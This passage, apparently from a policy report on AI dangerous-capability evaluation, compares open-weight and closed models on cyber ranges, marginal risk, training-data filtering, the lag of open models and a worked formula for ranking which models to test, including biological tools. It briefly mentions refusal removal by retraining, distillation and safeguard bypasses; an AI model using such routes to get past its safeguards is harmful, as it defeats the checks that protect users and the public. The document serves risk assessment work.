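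Kimi K3 is therefore too large for a home computer, but anyone who can rent servers can run it, and ordinary users can use it through a hosting company. Moonshot ran short of computing capacity and stopped taking new subscribers within days of the launch. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, expected major hosting platforms to offer the model once its weights were out, which would make it available to far more people than Moonshot could serve. Size still gives governments some leverage. NTIA observes that large and heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, which affects legal measures such as takedown requests. A small model with a dangerous skill is therefore more accessible than a huge one, even if both are free to download.

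UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* also lists several benefits of open release. Organisations can host a model privately, so that no data goes back to the developer, and adapt it to their own tasks. They can also rely on it not to change or become unavailable, an assurance Anthropic's customers lacked in June. Researchers can do safety work that requires the weights, as UK AISI's Model Transparency team does.

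Most of these benefits don't make misuse less likely, so they matter more to whether a developer should publish a model than to whether a government should test it. Defensive use is an exception. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) reports Moonshot's argument that open access helps people who audit old code that rarely gets a security review. If they find and fix the flaws first, attackers have less to exploit.

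### Marginal risk

A dangerous model may still add little to what people could already do. In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues defined the marginal risk of open models as how much they increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond that from closed models or existing technologies such as web search. They surveyed seven kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and scams, and found that most past studies did not clearly measure marginal risk. For instance, showing that a model can answer questions about a pathogen is weak evidence of marginal risk unless researchers also check what people could find online without the model.

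NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (July 2024) takes up the idea of marginal risk and sets three conditions for it. The risk has to be greater than the risk from similar models with closed weights, greater than the risk from other technology and smaller AI models, and additional to the risk from open weights already in circulation. After reading 332 public comments, the agency concluded that the evidence was not enough to justify restrictions or to rule them out for the future.

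It advised the government to keep watch, partly by measuring how long open models take to match closed ones. It also warned that proof that a model is too dangerous to release might always come after its release, because researchers mostly study models that are already out.

The size of a marginal risk depends heavily on the baseline. On Moonshot's in-house hacking test, Kimi K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks and Kimi K3.1 Pro, three months later, solved 81%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, by Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash scored 85.7%. K3.1 Pro was therefore a large advance on K3 but added nothing on this test to what the strongest open rival could do. If every developer compares its model with the strongest rival, open models as a group can become far more dangerous without any single release seeming to add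 much. NTIA anticipated this problem and cautioned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another.

Closed models are also a doubtful baseline for judging the risk of an open one. Maier reports that Moonshot defended its release partly by saying that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. But users of those models face monitoring and bans, so criminals can't use the same capabilities as easily. The contrast is sharpest with Mythos 5. Anthropic restricts who can use that model, yet K3.1 Pro matched its performance on UK AISI's new cyber ranges.

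Evidence that models add to existing risks has grown since 2024. O'Brien and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with a basic scientific background to obtain or make weapons of mass destruction, and that OpenAI took precautions with its ChatGPT Agent for a similar reason. In April 2026, UK AISI saw two closed models make some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since it began testing. Web search is a weak baseline for judging models like these because a search engine can't carry out an attack.

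Much of the argument is now about how soon open-weight models will catch up with closed ones. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match the abilities of today's best closed models in 2027, according to *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026).

Developers of closed models use the marginal-risk argument too. Anthropic objected to the June order partly on the grounds that other public models, such as GPT-5.5, could already do what the reported bypass had allowed. For evaluators, the argument is most useful for choosing among similar open models, since the first to reach a new level of capability deserves a fuller test than later ones.

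### Removing dangerous material from training

If anyone can train away a model's refusals, a developer might do better to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, UK AISI and Oxford University, tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one model on unfiltered text and the others on text from which they had removed documents that looked relevant to biological threats.

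A keyword list flagged any document with two or more suspicious terms, about 8–9% of the total. The strictest filter removed all of these. A milder filter did the same for most of the training, but in the last phase it passed the flagged documents to a small AI classifier and kept the ones classified as harmless. In that phase the milder filter removed about 5% of documents. Running the classifier used less than 1% of the compute needed for training.

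The team filtered the questions too, because a model could score 46% on the standard multiple-choice test of this knowledge just by picking the longest answer. The team dropped questions that other models could guess from the answer choices alone and made a harder version that did not show the choices together.

On that harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance, while their general knowledge seemed unharmed. They also resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of the relevant scientific text, over ten times more than models with the best existing safeguards could withstand. The team also tried adding deliberately false biology to the training text, but found no convincing benefit.

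The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, and none of the defences that the team tried, alone or together, held against every attack. O'Brien and colleagues note that a model probably adds little for a person who can already look up the information. They see the ability to use supplied information as an advantage in a closed model, because a developer could keep hazardous knowledge in a separate database and open it only to trusted users. The experiment also measured knowledge of facts rather than the ability to make a weapon, and Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as the models tested.

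Moonshot has tried something similar with hacking. According to Maier, the company found that its model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws during training, although nobody had set out to teach it this. For the open release of Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed security-related material from two later stages of training, including reinforcement learning, but kept the general programming tasks. It then compared the released version with one trained without the cuts. Each task was to take control of software such as the Linux kernel by exploiting a recently disclosed flaw. With three attempts per task, the released version solved 81% of the tasks and the other version solved 90.5%.

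Without the cuts, K3.1 Pro would have gained 57.2 percentage points over K3. The cuts took away 9.5 of those points, about a sixth. Timing may be one reason for the small effect. K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, so the base model had already learned whatever its original data contained, whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the start. The subject probably matters too. A keyword list can find documents about dangerous pathogens, but finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill whether the aim is to fix it or exploit it. Moonshot also wanted to keep its model good at programming.

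The comparison also doesn't show whether further training would restore the missing 9.5 points, which matters a great deal because anyone can retrain the model. Outsiders can now investigate this, since Moonshot has put the weights on Hugging Face, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Until someone does, evaluators have little reason to think the cuts make K3.1 Pro much less dangerous.

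### How well closed models stay contained

A thief who copied a closed model's weight files would have the same freedom as someone who downloads an open model, and the developer might not even know. Meta's LLaMA 1 is a partial precedent. Its weights leaked online in March 2023 although Meta had restricted who could have them, and Kapoor and colleagues cite the case as proof that such restrictions are hard to enforce. The leak shows that giving vetted outsiders the weights is much riskier than letting them use the model through a service. It doesn't show how easily someone could steal a model from a company's own servers, because Meta had handed out those weights deliberately.

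Distillation can spread a closed model's skills without access to its weights, because a rival can train a new model on the closed model's answers. The new model won't necessarily learn to refuse the same requests, and the original developer can't control who uses it. If the rival publishes the weights, anyone can download a model with some of the closed model's abilities. The developer can look for and ban accounts that collect answers in bulk, but that won't keep answers off the web, and DeepSeek-V3 may have been trained on some found there. It is hard to tell how much dangerous skill distillation passes on.

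Safeguards on a publicly available closed model can also fail. Anthropic reports that it, the US government, UK AISI and private testers together spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards before launch, without finding a method that worked across a wide range of cyber tasks. The company still expects someone to find one eventually, and suspects that no developer can currently prevent this. It therefore relies partly on monitoring, and keeps customers' data for 30 days to study and respond to attacks. The developer of a closed model has a chance to notice and repair a failure, but this advantage is smaller if an attacker needs to succeed only once.

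A model in internal use has the fewest users but may also have the fewest safeguards. UK AISI and CAISI tested versions of American closed models with system-level safeguards disabled, so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. An employee with access to such a version could do things that a customer can't. The June order covered Anthropic's own foreign staff, so the government evidently did not regard a model as safe just because it was inside the company.

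Unreleased models can become widely accessible very quickly. Within a week of launching Fable 5, Anthropic described it as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. An evaluator that ranked models only by their current accessibility would overlook this potential for change and put unreleased models last.

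## Timing tests by how far open-weight models trail closed ones

Even if a developer never widens access to a dangerous closed model, another company may publish the weights of a model that can do the same things. The lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. If evaluators know the usual lag, they can estimate when an open-weight model may have a dangerous capability they have just found in a closed one, and have their tests ready by then. UK AISI also sees the lag as time for network defenders to prepare. They can use the strongest closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get the same abilities without the safeguards.

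### How to measure the lag

The basic method is to test an open-weight model, find the first closed model that did as well on the same test, and count the time between their releases. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this for general ability, using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts old and new models on one scale. It measures the lag from the day a publicly available closed model first reached a score to the day the weights of the open model with that score became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had reached the same score. The lag was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 95 for Kimi K3, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo.

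Raschka gives a second figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days, which was the age of its score on 3 December. This figure grows by one each day until someone publishes a better open-weight model. It shows how out of date the best downloadable model is, but the first figure is the one to use for scheduling tests, because it measures how long a capability took to become downloadable.

The measured lag also depends on which dates are used. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as a service 12 days before it published the weights, so the lag is shorter if it is measured to the launch. Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, and counting from then would make the lag longer. An evaluator that tests closed models before release would learn of a new danger sooner and have longer to prepare.

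The lag also moves in jumps, because closed models come out months apart. Suppose the leading closed models came out in November and February, and an open-weight model follows in June. Its lag is seven months if it only equals the November model, but four if it does slightly better, because the first closed model to match it is then the February one.

### Britain's study of July 2026

UK AISI's first public analysis of the lag in cyber capability covered GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. AISI chose them because each was a contender for the most cyber-capable open-weight model when it was released. This selection rule is clearer than the one from February 2024. Both models were free to download, so AISI could choose them based on capability.

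The institute first gave the models 70 short tasks in skills such as finding flaws in software and breaking into websites. Eighteen were at the level of someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 at the level of an apprentice, 19 at the level of a practitioner and 8 at the level of an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the strongest models released four months before it. V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The 70 tasks are a subset of 96 that allows comparison with older models. A run with all 96 tasks and 20 times the token budget produced the same matches.

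The second test was "The Last Ones", the 32-step attack on a simulated company network that UK AISI and CAISI later used for Kimi K3. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, which put it level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading cyber model even when new.

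UK AISI summed up these results as a lag of 4 to 7 months. That range fits GLM-5.2, but V4 Pro's lag on the network must have been longer than 7 months. It makes sense to schedule tests by the better model's lag, because anyone can download a dangerous capability as soon as one open-weight model has it. The institute gives the network result less weight than the short tasks because it has far fewer cyber ranges than tasks. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to plan over the long term.

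The lag had been 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. That figure comes from the institute's internal tests, and the new one depends largely on a single model, so the evidence that the lag has shrunk is only moderately strong.

At the developers' advertised prices, the study found that a run of 100 million tokens on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. An attacker could make 71 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one Opus run, although extra attempts don't help with a step that the model can never do. On short tasks that both models solved every time, V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. The saving depends heavily on which model V4 Pro is compared with. CAISI found that V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive than GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model of similar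 ability.

UK AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it made no special effort to elicit their best performance. The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones, because it had no active defenders and the test did not penalize models for setting off alerts.

### Why CAISI's figures differ

On 1 May 2026, CAISI reported that V4 Pro trailed closed models by about eight months. Across nine benchmarks in five subjects, it performed much like GPT-5. In July, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older. In cyber, GLM-5.2 was similar to Opus 4.6, and UK AISI had already found that the two matched on the short tasks.

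| Open-weight model | Tester | Test | Closed model matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Cyber benchmarks | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | All subjects | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Simulated network | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | Short cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
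| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | Simulated network | None (below Sonnet 4.5) | Over 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | All subjects | GPT-5 | About 8 months |

The two agencies therefore disagree less than their headline figures make it seem. CAISI's eight-month figure is for the weaker of the two models and covers a wider range of subjects. CAISI was also comparing countries, and its figure can be read as the lag between open and closed models only because the leading Chinese models it tested were open-weight.

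Brand and Lambert (2026) criticize the eight-month figure in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, published in the newsletter Interconnects, and argue that three benchmarks account for the size of the gap. CAISI's scores support this. V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by 14 percentage points on a set of hacking puzzles, 16 on PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) and 17 on ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning). On the other six benchmarks it was ahead or no more than five points behind. CAISI gives its five subjects equal weight. The puzzles were the only cyber benchmark, ARC-AGI-2 was the only reasoning benchmark, and PortBench was one of two in software engineering, so the three carry half of the total weight (1/5 + 1/5 + 1/10). Brand and Lambert add that CAISI ran only part of the puzzle set on V4 Pro and scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboards.

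Their other objection is that CAISI tests models in a simple set-up, with a command line and a fixed token budget. Programmers use tools with more features, such as Claude Code, and developers train their models to work with them. Better tools would probably raise the scores of both open and closed models, so it isn't clear whether they would widen or narrow the lag. Brand, who wrote most of the criticism, thinks open-weight models are close behind closed ones, but Lambert thinks the gap is larger.

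CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked them to make V4 Pro look bad, but that doesn't show that three tests should carry half the weight. The weight on two of them, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, is easier to defend because CAISI used non-public questions that developers could not easily have trained on. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months on public ones. A real target is unlikely to resemble a published puzzle, so the longer lag may be the better guide to what a model can do for an attacker.

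Brand and Lambert point instead to Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks and has shown a gap of roughly 3 to 7 months since DeepSeek-R1. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at 4 months, up from 3 in an earlier estimate. So the gap in general ability shows no sign of the narrowing that UK AISI measured in cyber.

Stanford University's AI Index seems to show a much smaller gap, but it measures that gap by users' preferences, which are weak evidence about hacking. According to Fortune (2026), the index found that in March 2026 the top American model led the top Chinese one by only 39 points, or 2.7%, on Arena, which ranks models by users' votes. The percentage means little because the scale has an arbitrary zero. If the points work like chess ratings, users would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. A gap in points also doesn't show how many months it will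 take to close.

An evaluator can't use a model's general lag in place of its lag in cyber skills either. Kimi K3 trailed by only 95 days on Raschka's general measure. But in the joint British and American test, it took full control of the target in none of 41 exploit tasks, while the strongest models did so in about 20. The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain this. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a rival that trained on Claude's answers would pick up few of those skills. GLM-5.2, by contrast, lagged less in cyber than overall.

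### Kimi K3.1 Pro against Mythos 5

On 8 December 2026, UK AISI reported that open-weight models' lag behind closed ones had "broadly held" while the best open-weight models had become much more capable. It compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with Mythos 5, which represented the closed frontier of June 2026, on three new cyber ranges. It gave both models the same hacking tools, disabled Mythos 5's safeguards, and ran Kimi as Moonshot had released it.

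The first range described in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) is Doing Life, a small company network with antivirus software on every machine and the weaker login methods turned off. The model starts inside the network and has to complete 23 steps. Kimi finished in 3 of 10 attempts and reached step 20 on average, while Mythos 5 finished in 2 of 10 and reached step 19 on average. In the harder version, the model starts outside the network with no password and can reach only a flawed website. Kimi finished once in ten attempts, and Mythos 5 got no further than step 21.

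With only ten attempts each, these results don't show that Kimi is the better attacker. The 95% interval for the success rate on the first range runs from about 7% to 65% for Kimi and from 3% to 56% for Mythos 5, so either model could be considerably better than the other. UK AISI calls them comparable, which is the strongest claim the data can support.

Neither model completed the third range, Zero Energy, in 12 attempts. That range has stronger security than the 32-step network, and its builders did not plan a route in. A week earlier, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) had reported that both closed OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, with their cyber safeguards disabled. So the best closed models were still clearly ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

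Each of Kimi's successful attacks cost about $42, according to Martin, who notes that the institute gave no comparable figure for Mythos 5. An attacker would also pay for failed attempts. If those cost as much as successful ones, each success would cost on average about $140 on the first range and $420 on the harder version.

### Turning the lag into a date

The 32-step network is a good case for trying the method. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs. GPT-5.5 followed with 2 of 10. UK AISI tested both models in April 2026, so with a lag of 4 to 7 months, an evaluator should expect an open-weight model with similar abilities between August and November 2026.

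Kimi K3.1 Pro fits this window. Moonshot launched it in late October and published the weights on 4 November, about seven months after Mythos Preview appeared. Mythos 5 came out in early June, four and a half months before Kimi K3.1 Pro's launch and just under five months before the release of its weights.

The comparison is approximate, because the forecast started from an April model on one network and the December test used a June model on others. Epoch AI describes Mythos 5 as only a modest improvement on Mythos Preview in cyber benchmarks, so a model that matches Mythos 5 has probably reached the April level too. But DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash may have reached that level first, since it was out by October and scored higher than Kimi K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's own hacking test. Seven months is therefore best read as an upper limit on the lag from April.

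Kimi K3 completed the attack on the 32-step network once, in July, before the window opened. On average, it still trailed the leading closed models. But if the danger is that anyone can download a model able to finish the attack at all, that danger arrived after three months, and an evaluator that waited until August to begin testing would have been late.

In July there was also little reason to be confident that the old lag would apply. UK AISI had measured it against closed models released up to February, and warned that it did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump of the spring. They did, but one case isn't enough to show that the lag is reliable. Developers' choices also affect when open-weight models catch up. Without Moonshot's cuts to the training data, Kimi K3.1 Pro might have surpassed Mythos 5 and had a shorter measured lag.

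The same calculation for Zero Energy, starting from the results of 1 December 2026, gives a window of April to July 2027. The window would open earlier if counted from the date GPT-6 Astra first became available. Given what happened with Kimi K3, an evaluator would do well to have a suitable range and enough computing power ready before April, and to test each new leading open-weight model as it comes out.

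### What the lag leaves out

Open-weight models can become more dangerous even if their lag behind closed models stays the same. In 2025, they were catching up with closed models that could not finish an attack on a weakly defended network. By late 2026, after a similar delay, they were capable enough to get through a network with antivirus software. Interconnects AI says open-weight models are in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep gaining new abilities. Evaluators therefore need to know both how long the lag is and what the closed models could do when it began.

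The lag also depends on whether a few companies choose to publish their best models. On 3 December 2026, by Raschka's measure, the best open-weight model, which was Chinese, trailed closed models by 93 days, and the best American one trailed by 177. If Chinese developers stopped publishing weights, the lag in general ability could roughly double even if no closed model improved.

None of these figures can be used to predict when an open-weight model will become dangerous in biology. UK AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its cyber results. CAISI's biology questions test compliance rather than accuracy, and its general science benchmarks are no substitute. GPQA Diamond no longer separates strong models, so V4 Pro's score of one point below Opus 4.6 isn't good evidence that the lag is small. An evaluator that finds a new biological danger in a closed model therefore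 has no tested estimate of how soon open-weight models will pose the same danger, and would be safer checking for it in the next leading open-weight model than waiting four months.

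## Ranking the candidates, with a worked example

Once an evaluator has estimated what each model can do, who can get it and how soon an open-weight equivalent may appear, it has to decide which model to test next. No agency publishes how much weight it gives each consideration, so the example below uses made-up numbers. It shows how the considerations conflict, and doesn't reconstruct the method of UK AISI or CAISI.

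### Scoring four models

The example gives each model a score:

priority = p × a × v / c

Here p is the chance that the model exceeds a dangerous level of capability. Exposure, a, rates from 1 to 5 how easily people could get the model and misuse it. The third factor, v, is the chance that the test result changes a decision, such as a launch date or a warning to network defenders. Dividing by c, the number of weeks the test takes, gives the expected benefit per week of a small team's time. The formula treats all harms as equally severe.

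Model A is a closed developer's unreleased flagship. It will probably cross the dangerous level, but for now only the developer's staff can use it. The developer could still delay the launch or strengthen the safeguards. A full test would take four weeks.

Model B is a leading open-weight model. It is less likely to cross the level, but anyone can download it. A bad result could lead only to warnings or to precautions by hosting companies.

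Model C is a copy, with the refusals removed, of an open-weight model the evaluator has already tested. The test is quick, but the evaluator knows roughly what the results will be.

Model D is an open model for designing proteins. It is free to download, but using it takes some training in biology, so its exposure is 3 rather than 5.

| Model | p | a | v | c (weeks) | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
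| A: unreleased, closed | 0.8 | 1 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.10 |
| B: leading open-weight | 0.3 | 5 | 0.3 | 2 | 0.225 |
| C: modified copy | 0.3 | 5 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.075 |
| D: open biology model | 0.1 | 3 | 0.4 | 3 | 0.04 |

B ranks first, although A is far more likely to be dangerous. With six weeks available, the evaluator would test B and then A.

### How much the exposure weight matters

Suppose a second evaluator thinks that 5 exaggerates the exposure of open weights and uses 2 instead. B falls to 0.09 and C to 0.03, so A leads with an unchanged 0.10. If D's exposure falls in proportion, from 3 to 1.2, its score drops to 0.016. A overtakes B when the exposure of open weights falls below about 2.2. The two evaluators could therefore agree on every fact about the models and still disagree about whether to test A or B first.

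No measurement shows whether 5 or 2 is closer to the truth. Counting the people who could get each model doesn't help much. Billions of people could in principle download B, so a headcount would rank it first almost regardless of what it can do. But few of those people could run it, and even fewer want to cause harm.

In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, Carter and Butchello (2026) warn against confusing "openness" with "accessibility". A hosted service can reach more people than a downloadable model because users need less skill and no hardware to run it. The host can also still watch for misuse. The exposure score therefore combines the number of people who can use a model with the chance that someone could stop them from misusing it, since these can push the score in opposite directions.

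Their framework, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative published, comes close to quantifying how much more risk a downloadable model poses than a hosted one. It sorts biological tools into four levels of risk, with stricter checks on users at each higher level. A developer that keeps the weights and offers the tool through a hosted service may use the checks for the level below. In effect, releasing the full model counts as one extra level of risk, but the framework doesn't include a figure for how much riskier each level is, such as a factor of 2 or 5.

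A's exposure score is also debatable, because the 1 reflects only who can use the model today. If the evaluator scored the access planned for launch at 3, A would rise to 0.30 and overtake B, even with open weights scored at 5.

The other inputs are no more exact. If the evaluator's figures for p, a and v could each be wrong by a factor of two, their product could be wrong by a factor of eight, so there is little reason to treat C's 0.075 as meaningfully lower than A's 0.10. The ranking is more useful for finding the models that stay near the top or bottom under any plausible set of numbers.

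### What a result can change

If the exposure of open weights is set back to 5 and the evaluator can test B before its developer publishes the weights, v rises from 0.3 to 0.6, because the developer could still delay or cancel publication. B's score doubles to 0.45, although the model and the test are the same. But the time before publication may be short. The eleven days planned for Kimi K3 would not quite be enough for a two-week test.

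Decision theorists use the term "value of information" for how much better a choice becomes when the person making it learns something first. A small calculation shows why this differs from the chance of finding something bad. Suppose a precaution costs K, and leaving a dangerous model without it costs a larger amount, L. Without a test, the decision-maker can pay K for certain or accept an expected loss of pL, and will choose the smaller. A perfect test lets them pay K only when the model really is dangerous, which costs pK on average. The test is worth the difference:

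value of a perfect test = min(K, pL) − pK

With L at 10 and K at 3, the test is worth 0.7 when p is 0.1, 2.1 when p is 0.3, and 0.6 when p is 0.8. It is worth nothing when p is 1, because the decision-maker would take the precaution anyway. It is also worth nothing if no precaution exists.

The priority score rises steadily with p, so v has to be lower when a test would only confirm a danger everyone already expects. If that were true of A, its v might be 0.2, and its score would drop to 0.04, the same as D's. A v of 0.5 is defensible for A only if the test can reveal more than whether the model is dangerous, such as which safeguards fail and how quickly. The formula also undervalues reassuring results, because it multiplies v by the chance of danger even though a finding that a model is safe can change a decision, by letting a developer release it sooner or an evaluator move on to another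 model.

C scores low because it was changed in a familiar way. A copy trained on new material can deserve a higher score. The developers of Evo 2, an open model trained on DNA sequences, left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes a later study in which researchers trained the model further on data from 110 such viruses, giving it a modest ability to identify variants of the Covid virus that evade immunity. Tests of the original model would not have revealed this ability. If C were such a copy and v were 0.2, it would score 0.30 and rank above B.

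A test result can be useful even when the model is public and nobody can withdraw it. Microsoft researchers found that AI-generated protein sequences could get past the screening that DNA-synthesis companies apply to orders. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) reports that the finding prompted work on better detection methods. D's v of 0.4 is based on the assumption that a test of an open biology model could prompt a similar response.

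### When to override the score

D comes last in the example mainly because the formula treats all harms as equally severe. With a multiplier for severity, D overtakes A once its worst outcome is more than 2.5 times as bad as the others', and overtakes B at about 5.6 times. A pandemic could easily exceed that ratio. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* argues that evaluators should prioritise capabilities that could enable pandemic-scale harm and look for them before a model's release. Halstead, in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, adds that specialised biological tools may be more dangerous than the chatbots that have received most of the attention.

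But an unrestricted severity multiplier would make the ranking useless, because anyone could put a favoured model first by imagining a bad enough outcome. It would be more disciplined to decide in advance which outcomes justify an override, and to require a plausible account of how the model would contribute to one. For biology, that account has to cover laboratory work. Chan and colleagues report a randomised study of 153 people in which access to mid-2025 language models did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks. In another study, novices using language models were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet, but all the tasks were done on a computer.

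Harms such as emotional dependence can't be scored this way, because nobody has agreed on a dangerous level for them. Without one, the evaluator can't estimate p for a companion chatbot, and entering a low value would imply evidence of safety that the evaluator doesn't have. Setting aside some staff time to study these harms seems more honest than ranking those studies by score.

### The Global Risk Index

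In September 2025, RAND Europe, a research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published a ranking of biological tools called the *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools*. It covers specialised software for work such as designing proteins or predicting a pathogen's properties, and is meant partly for choosing which tools deserve deeper tests.

The team began with eight categories of tool. According to Zakaria, it found 890 tools in the scientific literature, 196 through experts and 45 through targeted searches, for a total of 1,131. It narrowed these to 367 that might have frontier capabilities, and then to 57 chosen to cover a range of tasks, designs and capabilities.

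The team assessed each of the 57 tools on two dimensions, "misuse-relevant capabilities" and "maturity & availability", and combined the results into a composite score. For capabilities, the team considered specific kinds of misuse for each category of tool. For protein-engineering tools, these include making a toxin more harmful. The second dimension covers both how developed a tool is and how easily people can get it, so it is broader than the exposure score in the example. Zakaria presents the composite results as three grades rather than points on a scale.

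| Grade | Number of tools | Share of the 57 |
|---|---|---|
| Red: recommended action | 13 | 23% |
| Amber: consider action | 15 | 26% |
| No immediate action required | 29 | 51% |

RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes several of the red tools as capable of tasks such as predicting mutations that may help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that 61.5% of the red tools were fully open source, which is 8 of the 13. It also cites a separate survey of 375 biological tools in which only 3% had any safeguards, so most tools may have few safeguards to remove.

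Chan and colleagues report that the index showed no correlation between a tool's misuse-relevant capability and its accessibility. An evaluator therefore has to check both capability and accessibility, and can't assume that developers are keeping the most dangerous tools private. With only 57 tools, though, a weak correlation in either direction could have gone unnoticed.

The index has rough counterparts to p and a but none to v or c. It would give the same grade to a tool whose developer is ready to restrict it and to one that thousands of people have already copied. Its grades are also based on judgement rather than testing. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience had defended this approach earlier in *Why we recommend risk assessments over evaluations for AI-enabled biological tools (BTs)*, where Smith, Rose and colleagues call assessments that draw on literature and expert views an effective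 and feasible alternative to testing. Using the index as a first stage would save time. At the three weeks that the example allows for D, testing all 57 tools would take 171 weeks, and testing only the 13 red ones would take 39.

The published index doesn't name the 57 tools. *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* (Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues, 2026) interprets this as a deliberate choice to avoid pointing criminals towards the most useful ones. Outsiders therefore can't check individual grades, but they can see the categories, the two dimensions and the overall results, which is more than UK AISI has published about how it ranks general-purpose models.

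Any such ranking also goes out of date. Most of the 57 tools were less than 18 months old when the team studied them. A tool's exposure can also rise after its assessment, because general-purpose AI agents can now operate specialist software for people who couldn't use it themselves. Chan and colleagues describe CRISPR-GPT, a system that helped junior researchers plan and carry out successful gene-editing experiments. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry body, therefore gives special attention to biological tools used by agents. If agents raised D's exposure from 3 to 5, its score would rise from 0.04 to about 0.07.

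RAND is building a successor, the Risk Index Observatory, to keep the assessments current. It plans to use automated searches to look for new tools and a language model to screen their technical descriptions, so that experts review only the tools that seem to need it. Governments would see more detail than the public.

### Alternatives to a ranking

An evaluator could instead test every model above a fixed threshold. This treats developers alike and avoids arguments about exposure, but the threshold may select more or fewer models than the staff can test. In the example, testing every model with a p of at least 0.25 would select A, B and C and leave out D. The tests would take seven weeks, including one on a copy from which the evaluator would learn little.

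A training-compute threshold would also leave out ESM3, a family of protein-design models, the smallest of which anyone can download. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) put the smallest version's training compute at 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, about a tenth of the EU's threshold. They judge that ESM3 could ease four of the seven steps towards a biological attack, but they acknowledge that this is subjective and cite other researchers who think today's biological tools are unlikely to add much real-world risk.

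Even that figure looks too high. The paper gives the model 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion training tokens, and the usual formula for training compute (six times their product) yields about 6.5 × 10^21 operations. The model would have had to go through its training data about 165 times to reach the published figure, so that figure more likely belongs to the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters. If so, the version anyone can download used less than a thousandth of the threshold compute. A ranking could still include it, because experts can assign it a p without considering compute.

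Keeping some staff time in reserve helps with models that arrive without much warning. Suppose the team begins A's four-week test the day before B's developer announces that it will publish the weights in two weeks. Without a reserve, the team must interrupt A's test or test B after publication, when the result is worth half as much. A team with a full calendar would have struggled to test Kimi K3 as quickly as UK AISI and CAISI did. Staff can use the reserved time to build new tests and drop that work when a model appears.

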